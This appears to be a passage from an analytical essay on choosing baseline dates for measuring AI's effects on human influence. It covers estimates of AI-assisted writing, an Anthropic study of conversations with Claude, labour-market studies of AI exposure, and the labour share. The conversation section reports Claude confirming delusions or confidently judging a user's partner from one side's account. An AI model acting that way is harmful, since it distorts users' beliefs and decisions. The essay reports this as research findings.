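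The measure picks out different workers than older measures do. Better-paid occupations tended to score higher, whereas an earlier assessment of machine learning in general had found no such pattern. Older measures of exposure to automation, together with wages, accounted for 60–72% of the differences in scores between occupations. If an economist moves the start date from 2012 to 2022 and also switches to this measure, the loss may therefore look different because it covers different years or because it covers different workers.

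### How much writing is AI-assisted?

Researchers can estimate how much text AI has written by comparing recent text with text from before ChatGPT, when few people could have had a language model write for them. Biomedical research is especially convenient for this because the PubMed database holds millions of dated abstracts. *Delving Into PubMed Records*, for example, traces how medical vocabulary has changed since ChatGPT's launch.

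Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed their method from studies of excess deaths during the pandemic. They counted how many of 15.1 million abstracts from 2010–2024 contained each word, and compared its frequency in 2024 with what the earlier trend predicted. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) give the formula in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, an earlier version of the study:

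expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

If a word had become less common from 2021 to 2022, they counted the change as zero, so the expected share never fell below the 2022 level. They left out 2023 because ChatGPT could already have affected it. Suppose 10% of abstracts contained a word in 2021 and 11% in 2022. The expected share for 2024 is then 13%. If the actual share is 18%, the surplus is 5 percentage points, and AI presumably helped with at least 5% of abstracts.

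The surplus for the word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points. "Delves" was still rare in 2024, but it was 28 times as common as expected. Counting a single word misses every AI-assisted abstract that doesn't contain it, so Kobak and colleagues also counted abstracts with at least one word from a group. A group of 291 rare words gave a surplus of 13.6 points, and a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. The average, 13.5%, is their lower bound for the share of 2024 abstracts written with AI help. At about 1.5 million papers a year, that is at least 200,000. The lower bound was about 5% for the United Kingdom and 20% for China, though native English speakers may be better at removing words that sound like ChatGPT.

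Vocabulary also changes for other reasons. In 2021 the surplus for four words about the pandemic, such as "covid", was 6.9 points, but those words described a new subject. A new disease or a fashionable research topic would not explain the surplus words in 2024, because almost all of them concerned style.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, explain why the surplus is much too low as an estimate. Let h be the share of human-written papers that contain a word, m the share of AI-assisted papers that do, and s the share of papers that are AI-assisted. The word's overall frequency f is then

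f = (1 − s) × h + s × m

and solving for s gives

s = (f − h) / (m − h)

Nobody can observe m directly, but it cannot exceed 1, so s must be at least (f − h) / (1 − h). In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. The surplus is 17 points, but the new lower bound on s is 0.17/0.67, or 25%. The bound is higher than the surplus because some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway.

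Holzwarth and colleagues then looked for groups of words so common that nearly every AI-assisted paper should contain at least one of them. In that case m is close to 1, so the lower bound is close to the true share. In simulated data, where they knew the true share, the method was never off by more than 2 percentage points. They applied it to 1.2 million open-access papers.

| Share with signs of AI assistance | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
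|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

One edited paragraph can be enough for a paper to count toward the 89%, so the figure does not mean that AI wrote 89% of the text. For random 255-word passages from anywhere in a paper, the figure was 40%. It was 68% for passages from the discussion section, where researchers interpret their results, and 32% for the methods section, where they describe what they did. This difference matters for human influence because AI can change a paper's message more by rewriting an interpretation than by tidying up a list of chemicals. But word counts cannot show whether AI supplied the argument or just corrected the grammar.

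These estimates rely on the old trend continuing, which becomes harder to believe every year. People may pick up words ChatGPT overuses from reading its text, or avoid those words so they don't sound like it. Holzwarth and colleagues think both effects are smaller than that of direct AI editing. A mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley gives their view some support, since over 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing.

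Another method is to have a language model write sample texts and measure how closely published texts resemble them. The results vary with the model and instructions used, which is why two studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 got 35% and 18%. For text outside science, Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) that AI accounted for up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases by late 2024, and about 18% of the text in consumers' complaints about financial companies. Press releases are closer than biomedical papers to the widely consumed content that Kulveit and colleagues want to track, but most people read few of either.

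### If the baseline already contains AI text

All these methods assume that people wrote the earlier text. Suppose instead that a language model with the same favourite words had already written a share c of it. The researcher then measures a baseline frequency of (1 − c) × h + c × m instead of h. If m is known, the estimate becomes

estimated share = (s − c) / (1 − c)

which is always lower than the true share s. With 5% AI text in the baseline, a true share of 89% comes out as 88%, but a true share of 13.5% comes out as 9%. A contaminated baseline therefore hardly affects the latest figures for full papers, though it could have hidden a third of the AI use in a year when there was little of it.

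A growing amount of AI text distorts the estimate more than a constant amount would, because the researcher projects the growth forward too. If AI wrote 1% of abstracts in 2021 and 3% in 2022, the formula would treat 7% as normal in 2024. It would then estimate a true share of 20% as 14%.

Biomedical abstracts show little sign of GPT-3 use before ChatGPT. Kobak and colleagues found that the words that were unusually common in 2020–2022 were almost all about the pandemic, and that style words became unusually common only after ChatGPT. GPT-3 may have overused different words, so a few abstracts written with it could have gone undetected, but large-scale use should have changed the style somehow.

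The word "delve" is no more common in machine translations from 2019 than in human writing. If such translations are equally common before and after 2022, they don't affect the estimated share of new AI writing. But they are part of the remaining text, so that text is not all human-written.

The same question arises when testing programs that try to detect AI in single texts. They are often run on papers from before ChatGPT, and every alarm is assumed to be false. Holzwarth and colleagues left one detector out of their overview of earlier estimates because it reported a lot of AI use in papers from before 2022. That is sensible for research papers. But on a website full of old machine translations, some alarms might be correct, and a researcher who assumed that people wrote everything would count them as errors and reject the detector.

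### Conversations that could disempower people

Researchers can compare today's papers with papers from 2012, but they can't make a similar comparison for conversations with chatbots. The largest study of how these conversations affect people's control over their own lives is by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, from January 2026. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a single week in December 2025.

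They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, which is whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. For example, when a user asks whether their partner is manipulative, Claude may confidently say yes after hearing only one side.

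Versions of Claude rated the private conversations, so the researchers did not have to read them. A smaller model removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The rates below are approximate and come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential for | What a severe case looks like | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
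|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but chatbots have many users. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the rate they found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. The rate varies greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of the total. If more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would therefore fall even if no one else gained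 control over their life.

The study found few signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. In another 0.018%, they had done something they apparently regretted, such as sending a partner a message Claude had written. Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never tell it.

Most of these users actively asked Claude what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and seldom objected to the answer. Someone who freely asks for advice is exercising some control, even if the advice turns out badly. Sharma and colleagues distinguish this from gradual disempowerment, which is more permanent and affects whole institutions, but they suggest a link. People who work with AI may outcompete people who work without it. If they also let AI make their value judgements, more and more important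 work will reflect values that are not theirs.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, disempowering potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Even in this sample, the rate of moderate or severe potential stayed below 10%. People talked to Claude more about risky topics such as relationships, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the change of topic cannot fully explain the increase. Signs of actual harm increased in the summer of 2025 and then declined.

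Better models could produce a similar trend by themselves. Suppose users rate 100 conversations, of which 60 are complaints about simple mistakes and 4 have disempowering potential. If a new model makes fewer mistakes and the complaints drop to 20, users rate only 60 conversations, and 4 of them still have disempowering potential. The rate has risen from 4% to almost 7%, although users' control over their lives hasn't changed. The researchers mention this possibility and cannot rule it out.

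This series begins almost two years after ChatGPT's release, which is too late even for a November 2022 start, and Anthropic opened Claude to the public only in 2023. Nobody in 2012 was asking a chatbot like Claude whether to leave their partner, so one could enter a zero for that year. But people were asking friends, internet forums and fortune tellers, and some did whatever they were told. If such a person now follows Claude instead, the rate of potentially disempowering AI conversations rises from zero, though the person has no less control than before. To compare 2012 with today, a researcher would need to know how often people let *anyone* else decide for them, and chat records cannot show that.

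### Language models before ChatGPT

A November 2022 baseline already includes some commercial use of large language models. OpenAI began giving developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. The following March it reported that more than 300 applications were using the model, which produced 4.5 billion words a day on average, as much text as 18 million abstracts of 250 words. Much of that output was probably never published. Marketing staff could use products such as Jasper to write advertisements and blog posts.

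Programmers started using AI even earlier. GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next lines of code as a programmer types, became publicly available in June 2022, after a year of testing with a limited group. GitHub said at the time that Copilot was writing nearly 40% of the code in popular languages such as Python, counting only files where programmers had switched it on. An indicator of how much code people write themselves should start before Copilot, because by November 2022 it may already have fallen. Frank and colleagues doubt that Copilot had much effect on other occupations, such as lawyers or office staff, and for them the five months between the releases of Copilot and ChatGPT hardly matter.

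The baseline also contains a decade of predictive machine learning, including the recommenders behind most viewing on YouTube. A researcher who measures from November 2022 has to decide whether to count later versions of these systems, such as a fraud detector that a bank installs in 2024 to replace an older one.

### Is AI the same as chatbots?

November 2022 is a practical start date because everyone can agree on the day ChatGPT was released, people noticed the release, and hundreds of millions of them went on to use it. The transformer paper also has an exact date, but almost nobody outside research used a transformer that year. ChatGPT also came late enough for researchers to have good data from before its release, such as five years of monthly word frequencies. The date may not work as well for studying jobs, where Frank and colleagues call it a "faulty natural experiment."

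The main objection is that the date equates AI with chatbots. Several of the indicators Kulveit and colleagues propose concern AI that most people never talk to, such as systems that spend money without supervision or advise security services. People can read a letter a chatbot wrote for them before sending it, but they may not know that fraud-detection software froze their bank account. Personal use is easier to see and count, so a researcher who starts with ChatGPT may end up measuring the uses of AI that people control most.

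Organisations also adopted language models later than individuals did. The Census Bureau's survey found very few American firms using AI in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release. Employees may have been using ChatGPT without telling anyone, but probably few firms had handed it important decisions by then. AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision arrived later still. For decisions within organisations, November 2022 is therefore too late to capture the spread of predictive systems and too early to mark the arrival of agents.

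The objection is weaker for writing and personal advice, where chatbots were the main change. A researcher can start those indicators in November 2022 and describe the result as the change since chatbots became popular. Calling it the change since AI began would leave out people like the Australians who received automated debt notices in 2016, and would treat whatever influence they had lost by 2022 as normal.

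## Does the labour market show a break at November 2022?

Economists have tested November 2022 more thoroughly than the other three start dates, because many treat ChatGPT's release as the point when AI began to affect jobs. They still disagree about the size of the effect, but less about its date. Several American data series for occupations exposed to AI changed direction before ChatGPT came out, and the decline that is hardest to explain without AI seems to have begun well after.

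### A break or a pre-trend?

Suppose an economist runs an event study on two groups of occupations. Employment in the less exposed group stays at 100, while employment in the more exposed group follows one of two paths.

| Employment in the more exposed group | November 2021 | November 2022 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a break | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| With a pre-trend | 106 | 100 | 94 |

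A researcher who looks only at the last two columns finds a loss of 6 points in both cases, and so cannot tell a break from a pre-trend. A break would suggest that something happened around November 2022, whereas in the pre-trend case the group was already losing 6 points a year and ChatGPT's release made no visible difference.

Looking at the earlier years can also mislead. The cause of a group's decline may change in November 2022 without changing the slope of the line. And if the group stood at 100 for years before a short boom raised it to 106, the fall back to 100 was a return to normal, which cannot explain the next 6-point fall.

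### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known evidence for an effect after ChatGPT comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The three Stanford economists used records from ADP, which runs the payroll for about one in six American workers. They sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score, then followed employment in each group by age.

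They revised the paper in August 2026 with data up to June and summarised it in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. As the title suggests, they found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the whole economy. Workers aged 22–25 were the exception. Since November 2022 their employment had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. If exposed jobs had kept pace, employment in them would have stood at 110 instead of 89:

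shortfall = 1 − 89/110 = 19%

Only about half of the shortfall is therefore an actual loss of jobs. The rest is growth that young people in exposed occupations missed.

The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. It arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, as dismissals and departures did not increase much. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment fell mostly in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their work.

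Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive and do not claim that AI caused all of them. As evidence that AI played a part, they note that the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or control for remote work. Young workers in exposed jobs had also returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, so the end of a boom cannot explain the whole decline.

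Their caveats are substantial, though. The gap shrinks when they account for education, which could mean that young graduates are struggling in general and exposed occupations employ more of them. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, especially because of differences in the education, health care and public administration sectors.

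Government records show a similar pattern. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a study by Tucker, who found that early-career hiring fell in AI-exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release. However, the adjusted results suggest that some of these trends may have started earlier.

### Advertisements peaked in spring 2022

Employers usually advertise a job before they fill it, so a slowdown in hiring should appear in advertisements before it appears on payrolls. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) studied more than 238 million American job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025, using the same exposure score as the Stanford economists. They found that advertisements for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply during the rest of the year. The Federal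 Reserve started raising interest rates that March.

Both economists work for Google, which sells AI and has an interest in the answer. But according to Frank and colleagues, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used a different exposure measure and also concluded that advertisements for exposed jobs began their relative decline before ChatGPT.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also doubt that employers could have reacted to ChatGPT so quickly. Among software engineers and customer service workers, the two occupations the Stanford paper used as examples, almost half of the decline among young workers had already happened by June 2023. Companies could not build ChatGPT's model into their own software until March 2023, and OpenAI released a version with security guarantees for businesses only that August. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large American firms planned to use AI within six months to produce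 goods or services.

This argument works well against the idea that AI had already replaced the missing staff. It is weaker against the idea that expectations about AI reduced hiring, because a manager who thinks AI will soon do junior work can stop hiring before using any AI. But expectations are unlikely to explain a fall in hiring in the spring of 2022, when few managers outside technology companies would have been thinking about language models.

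### How a hiring slowdown shrinks the youngest group

Iscenko and Curto Millet think a general fall in hiring can look like a problem specific to young workers. For example, an occupation might have 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65, or 4,400 in all. If employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year, everyone gets a year older, the 65-year-olds retire, and no new 22-year-olds arrive.

The number of workers aged 22–25 has fallen by 25%, from 400 to 300. The number aged 26–30 is still 500, because as many people turned 26 as turned 31. Total employment has fallen by only 2.3%. An economist comparing age groups would conclude that young workers were in crisis, even though employers had treated every age the same.

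Job advertisements fit this account. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI fell roughly in parallel after spring 2022, and that junior ones stabilised sooner. If AI were replacing beginners in particular, junior vacancies should have fallen further than senior ones.

Ageing also weakens one of the Stanford economists' reasons for suspecting AI, which is that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Suppose employers in the imaginary occupation cut their hiring of 22-year-olds by a fifth in mid-2022 and keep it at that level. The group aged 22–25 is then 5% smaller after one year, 10% after two, 15% after three and 20% after four. It stops shrinking at that point because employers hired everyone in it at the lower rate.

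A single lasting cut can therefore produce a gap that widens for four years. The measured gaps, 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026, are close to this path. The match may be a coincidence, since real employers hire people of all ages and the decline was faster at first in some occupations. If the gap keeps widening well beyond 2026, a one-off cut in 2022 will no longer plausibly explain it.

None of this shows why employers cut hiring. The youngest group would have shrunk in the same way if AI had been the reason.

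### Unemployment claims and a search for breaks

Frank and colleagues looked for the turning point in unemployment insurance claims. American states report each month how many people are claiming benefits and what their last occupation was. From these reports the researchers calculated a risk for 22 broad groups of occupations in each state, from January 2015 to October 2025:

unemployment risk = 4 × claimants / (4 × claimants + employed people)

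The 4 is there because the states count claimants for only one week of the month. The results below are averages for each period.

| Occupations | 2015–19 | 2020–21 | 2022 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 3.8% | 6.4% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Office and administrative support | 3.3% | 9.2% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Construction | 11.8% | 16.9% | 8.4% | 8.8% |

Compared with 2022, the risk rose by 87% in computing, the most exposed group, and by 5% in construction, the least exposed. Because the risk was so low in 2022, this difference is weak evidence of an effect of ChatGPT. For office staff, who are also highly exposed, the risk was slightly lower in 2023–25 than before the pandemic.

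The quarterly figures show the timing more clearly. In the most exposed occupations, the risk reached a low in early 2022, began to rise well before November, and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. If language models were driving the increase, it should have continued as more people used them.

The data are weak for California, which has the country's largest technology industry. The state reported no claimants from computing occupations in 48 of the 70 months from January 2020, presumably because of a reporting problem. Frank and colleagues got the same national result without California, but that result doesn't show what happened to programmers there. In the available data, California is one of a few states where the risk in computing rose after the launch.

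Frank and colleagues also had a program search for breaks without giving it a date. They ran it separately for five groups of occupations, from least to most exposed. The program divided each series into periods so that the monthly values stayed as close as possible to their period's average. It could use up to ten breaks, with a penalty for each additional one, and every period had to last at least 12 months.

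None of the five groups had a break in November 2022. All five had breaks in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022. The three most exposed groups had another in April or June 2023, which the researchers describe as a flattening or a fall in the risk.

This is weaker evidence against November 2022 than it appears. The breaks in 2020, 2021 and 2022 are exactly 12 months apart, the shortest gap the program allowed, so that minimum probably influenced the dates. After a break in April 2022, the next could not come before April 2023, when the two most exposed groups have theirs. The program could have placed a break in November 2022 only by dropping the one in April 2022. The least exposed occupations also have a break in April 2022, so that break cannot mark something that happened only to jobs exposed to AI. The gradual rise in the quarterly figures is better evidence of an early start than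 the exact break dates.

### Graduates looking for a first job

New graduates often can't claim unemployment insurance, so claims miss many of the people the Stanford economists worry about. For them, Frank and colleagues used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They compared each graduating class's share of new first jobs in the most exposed occupations with its share of all new first jobs:

gap = 100 × (share of exposed jobs − share of all jobs) / share of all jobs

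If the class of 2022 took 20% of all first jobs begun in a given month but 18% of those most exposed to AI, its gap was −10%. Both before and after ChatGPT's release, the classes of 2021 and 2022 did significantly worse on this measure than the classes of 2013–2020 had at the same stage. They had no such shortfall in the least exposed jobs. But they also got fewer of the better-paid jobs, whether or not AI could do much of the work, which suggests that the market had become harder for graduates generally.

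One result shows how a data set's end date can create an apparent break. Graduates in highly exposed jobs had usually found work sooner than their classmates, but in the classes of 2023 and 2024 they seemed to take longer. But the records of new jobs end in December 2024, so the researchers could follow the latest classes for less time. When they followed every class for the same 12 months, 2023 graduates in exposed jobs had still found work sooner than their classmates, by about as much as in the classes before the pandemic.

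Some of their evidence does look like a change after ChatGPT's release. The extra pay that came with a more exposed first job was about 70% smaller for jobs that began after the release. But the salaries are estimates from a commercial model, and the comparison splits the data at the release date, so it has the same problem as the studies that Frank and colleagues criticise.

### Interest rates as a rival cause

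When borrowing gets more expensive, companies often postpone expansion, and hiring is among the easiest things to delay. Iscenko and Curto Millet calculate that about 38% of workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. They consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital. Advertisements for exposed jobs also fell more than those for other jobs in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

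Frank and colleagues tested the idea with their unemployment data. In simplified form, their model was

log₁₀(risk) = a × exposure × after + b × exposure × rate + other terms

Here "after" is 1 from December 2022 onwards and 0 before, and "rate" is the Federal Reserve's interest rate in percent. Without the term with b, which lets interest rates affect exposed and unexposed jobs differently, the estimate of a was 0.261. That would mean that the risk in a fully exposed occupation had risen by 82% relative to an unexposed one, because 10 to the power of 0.261 is 1.82. With the term included, a fell to −0.110 and was no longer statistically significant.

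The model can't prove that interest rates were responsible. The Federal Reserve's rate had been above 3% in only two months before ChatGPT's launch, October and November 2022, so the data contain very few months with high rates or ChatGPT but not both. The Federal Reserve also sets its rate partly in response to the job market, so interest rates and the job market affect each other.

Frank and colleagues regard this overlap as their main point. In a good natural experiment, an outside event changes one thing and leaves everything else much as it was. ChatGPT launched eight months after interest rates began their steepest rise in four decades. Technology companies were also ending their pandemic hiring boom, and it was the first tax year in which American firms had to spread the deduction for software developers' salaries over five years instead of taking it all at once. The researchers know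 of no peer-reviewed estimate of how the tax change affected employment. A study that compares jobs before and after November 2022 combines the effects of all these changes with any effect of AI.

This study is also linked to a company that sells AI, since Microsoft's AI Economy Institute helped fund it. But readers do not need to trust the researchers' view of AI to assess the study's argument about the date, because anyone can check when interest rates rose.

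### The Stanford economists' reply

The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had already answered the argument about interest rates in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). They used estimates by Zens and colleagues of how strongly employment in different occupations responds to interest rates, and found that occupations more exposed to AI were less sensitive to rates on average. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. They then divided occupations into a more and a less rate-sensitive half. In both halves, young people's employment fell more than average in the jobs most exposed to AI.

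Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same work by Zens and colleagues for the opposite view, because it found that interest rates particularly affect workers whose tasks are easy to automate. But language models can't necessarily do those tasks. The Stanford comparison is more direct, but the estimates cover broad occupations and workers of all ages. Employers may well react to higher rates by hiring fewer 23-year-old analysts while keeping older ones.

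The Stanford economists conceded a good deal on timing. In a stricter version of their analysis, they controlled for monthly changes in each firm's total employment. If a software company cut all its teams by a third in 2023, the cuts would deepen the decline in the simple comparison, because most of the company's jobs are exposed to AI. They would hardly count in the stricter version, because exposed and less exposed staff at the company fared equally badly.

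With this control, the decline among young workers became significant only in 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier decline. The stricter estimate grew to about 16% by October 2025. Their August 2026 revision reports that estimates of this kind still point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to the exact setup of the analysis.

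This control could also remove some of AI's effect. If a company used AI to shrink every department equally, comparing workers within the company would not reveal the effect. The 2024 date therefore marks when exposed young workers began to do clearly worse than their colleagues, which may be later than AI's first effect on hiring.

### Coders and recent graduates

An early effect of language models seems most likely to appear among programmers. Crane and Soto (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found in *AI and Coder Employment* that the number of coders in the United States had continued to grow, but by about 3 percent a year less than before ChatGPT.

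To check whether coders just happened to work in struggling industries, they calculated how fast coding jobs would have grown if coders had kept a constant share of the jobs in each industry:

expected growth = Σ (share of coders in industry × growth of industry)

About 40% of coders work for firms that design computer systems for others. If that industry grew by 5% and the others by 1%, the expected growth in coder employment would be 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1%, or 2.6%. Slower growth would suggest that something affected coders in particular. Crane and Soto found such a shortfall and concluded that the slowdown was not simply due to weak industries.

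Their result is some of the best evidence for a change specific to one exposed occupation. It is weaker evidence about the date, because they chose November 2022 in advance as the "most natural breakpoint", when most managers probably became aware of what language models could do. If the slowdown had begun in April 2022, growth would still be lower after November than before. Their control would not remove the effect of the tax change either, because the change made developers more expensive in every industry.

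In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) compared the unemployment of recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years, without committing to a start date. They argue that 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect on graduates to show, and that the pandemic makes it difficult to choose a base year. Comparing the same months matters because unemployment among recent graduates is nearly 2 percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

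They found no significant increase in unemployment among young graduates in 2026, either in absolute terms or relative to older graduates and young people without a degree. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one. They found some sign that unemployment was higher in occupations that people can do remotely.

Comparing 2026 with the average of several earlier years avoids relying on one odd year, but it can hide a gradual rise. Suppose summer unemployment was 6% in 2022, 7% in 2023, and 8% in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The 2026 rate is only 0.75 points above the 7.25% average for the four earlier years, although unemployment has risen by 2 points since the summer before ChatGPT's release. Fairlie and Wu's finding is strong evidence against a sudden jump in summer 2026, but weaker evidence against a slow increase since 2022.

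### France, Denmark and Norway

Other countries had different tax rules and technology industries, so they offer a partial check on the American explanations. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* (French central bank, October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21–29.

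That timing fits ChatGPT better than the timing of the American advertisements does. But the European Central Bank had begun raising interest rates in July 2022, so the two causes overlap in France as well. Bergeaud and colleagues also found that fewer contracts were ending. When fewer people leave, employers need fewer replacements, so hiring can fall without job losses. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported intensive use of AI and other firms.

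As in the American data, jobs exposed to AI are often jobs that people can do from home. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in French office occupations and argues that remote jobs are easier to automate. Employers might equally hesitate to hire beginners they would have to train remotely. Exposure scores alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

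In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. Their 2025 study found effects on earnings and hours very close to zero, as Iscenko and Curto Millet report. Early-career employment had declined in Denmark too, but comparisons between workplaces suggested that AI was not the reason.

Frank and colleagues report that a second round in July 2026 found almost universal chatbot use in workplaces that supported it, and still no measurable effect on earnings. Users and non-users earned different wages, but this difference predated ChatGPT. A researcher who looked only at wages after November 2022 could easily have mistaken it for an effect of the chatbot.

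If AI is affecting employment, the effect should appear early in Norway, where 35% of workers used generative AI at work in 2025, compared with an EU average of 15%. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) describes a study that compared young workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after ChatGPT's release. Using three methods, the researchers found no evidence that AI had made young workers particularly vulnerable.

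### November 2022 as a date for jobs

The studies place the change at quite different times, depending on what they measure.

| Series | When it changed |
|---|---|
| Unemployment risk in exposed American occupations | From early 2022 |
| Advertisements for the most exposed American jobs | From March–April 2022 |
| Young people's permanent hires in exposed French jobs | From the end of 2022 |
| Young Americans' employment in exposed jobs, compared within firms | From 2024 |
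| Summer unemployment of recent American graduates | No significant rise by 2026 |

Some of this spread is normal, because firms react to bad news by cutting job advertisements before they cut staff, and they may take a year or two to reorganise around a new tool. But the early changes in the United States came before ChatGPT could have caused them, and the 2024 change came more than a year after its launch. An event study that treats November 2022 as the start of AI's effect on American jobs is therefore likely to attribute to AI some losses that had other causes.

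AI may have affected the labour market even though November 2022 is the wrong start date. Interest rates may have started the decline in 2022, and AI may have prolonged it from 2024. The evidence for an effect of AI is strongest for coders and for young workers in jobs where people use it to automate tasks. Frank and colleagues' analysis ends in October 2025, and they say their findings are not a forecast.

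Researchers can still use November 2022 as a reference level for employment, but 2022 was an unusually good year for workers in occupations exposed to AI. Part of any loss since then is therefore a return to the conditions of the late 2010s.

Employment is also only one way people have influence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay, so exposed workers who kept their jobs do not seem to have lost much bargaining power over wages so far. Payroll records can't show whether those workers still make the decisions or just approve what an AI system has prepared. The fall in junior hiring may matter more for influence later. A bank that hires few trainee analysts now may have few experienced people in 2040 who can tell when its software is wrong.

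## How much does the measured loss change with the start date?

Data on labour's share of income, the first indicator that Kulveit and colleagues propose, are available for both 2012 and 2026. In the United States, this share has fallen by roughly 4.5 percentage points whether the start date is 2012, 2017 or 2019, but by only about 2 points since 2022. Data on the share of web traffic that comes from people also go back to 2012, and whether that share has risen or fallen depends on the start year.

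### What the labour share measures

The labour share is the part of economic output that workers receive as pay, including benefits. It was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The figure covers businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of GDP, and leaves out government, non-profit organisations and households. Nobody can observe how much of a self-employed person's income is pay and how much is profit, so the Bureau assumes that self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees do.

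The share falls when pay grows more slowly than prices and productivity together. The essay *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* gives a simple equation:

growth of labour share = growth of hourly pay − growth of prices − growth of productivity

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 4.5%, the prices of what businesses produce by 4.1%, and productivity by 2.1%. The labour share therefore shrank by about 1.7%, from just under 54% to 53.0%.

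AI could affect any of these terms. If it makes staff more productive and their pay doesn't keep up, the labour share falls. But a jump in prices also lowers the share. In the second quarter of 2026, prices rose at an annual rate of 7.0% and the labour share dropped by more than half a point. *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes that spring and summer as a period of oil-driven inflation.

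The labour share also combines the pay of very different workers, so it goes up if chief executives get a large raise and everyone else gets nothing.

### Was the share stable for a century?

Kulveit and colleagues claim that the American labour share has stayed near 60% for over a century. They cite the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who in 1961 listed the share's constancy among the basic facts of economic growth, and the Penn World Table, an international database. The database's series, *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices* (2026), begins only in 1950, so it can't support the whole claim. Since then the share has ranged from a high of 64.9% in 1970 to a low of 56.8% in 2023.

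The labor share was roughly stable in the twentieth century. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2026) finds that it stayed near 63% until the early 2000s and then began a sustained decline. By 2022 it was at its lowest level since the Great Depression, according to research by Loukas Karabarbounis quoted in the blog post *Capital versus Labor Share of Income* (2026).

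Much of this decline came before deep learning. An annual series, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025), puts the share at 67.7% in 2000, 61.3% in 2012 and 58.3% in 2024. Of the 9.4 points lost since 2000, 6.4 were lost by 2012. The Penn World Table gives nearly the same proportion, about two-thirds. All four start dates therefore leave out most of the decline since 2000.

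This barely weakens Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because they worry about the labour share falling towards zero, and the difference between 64% and 57% is small by comparison. But it matters a great deal to someone trying to detect the first few points of such a fall.

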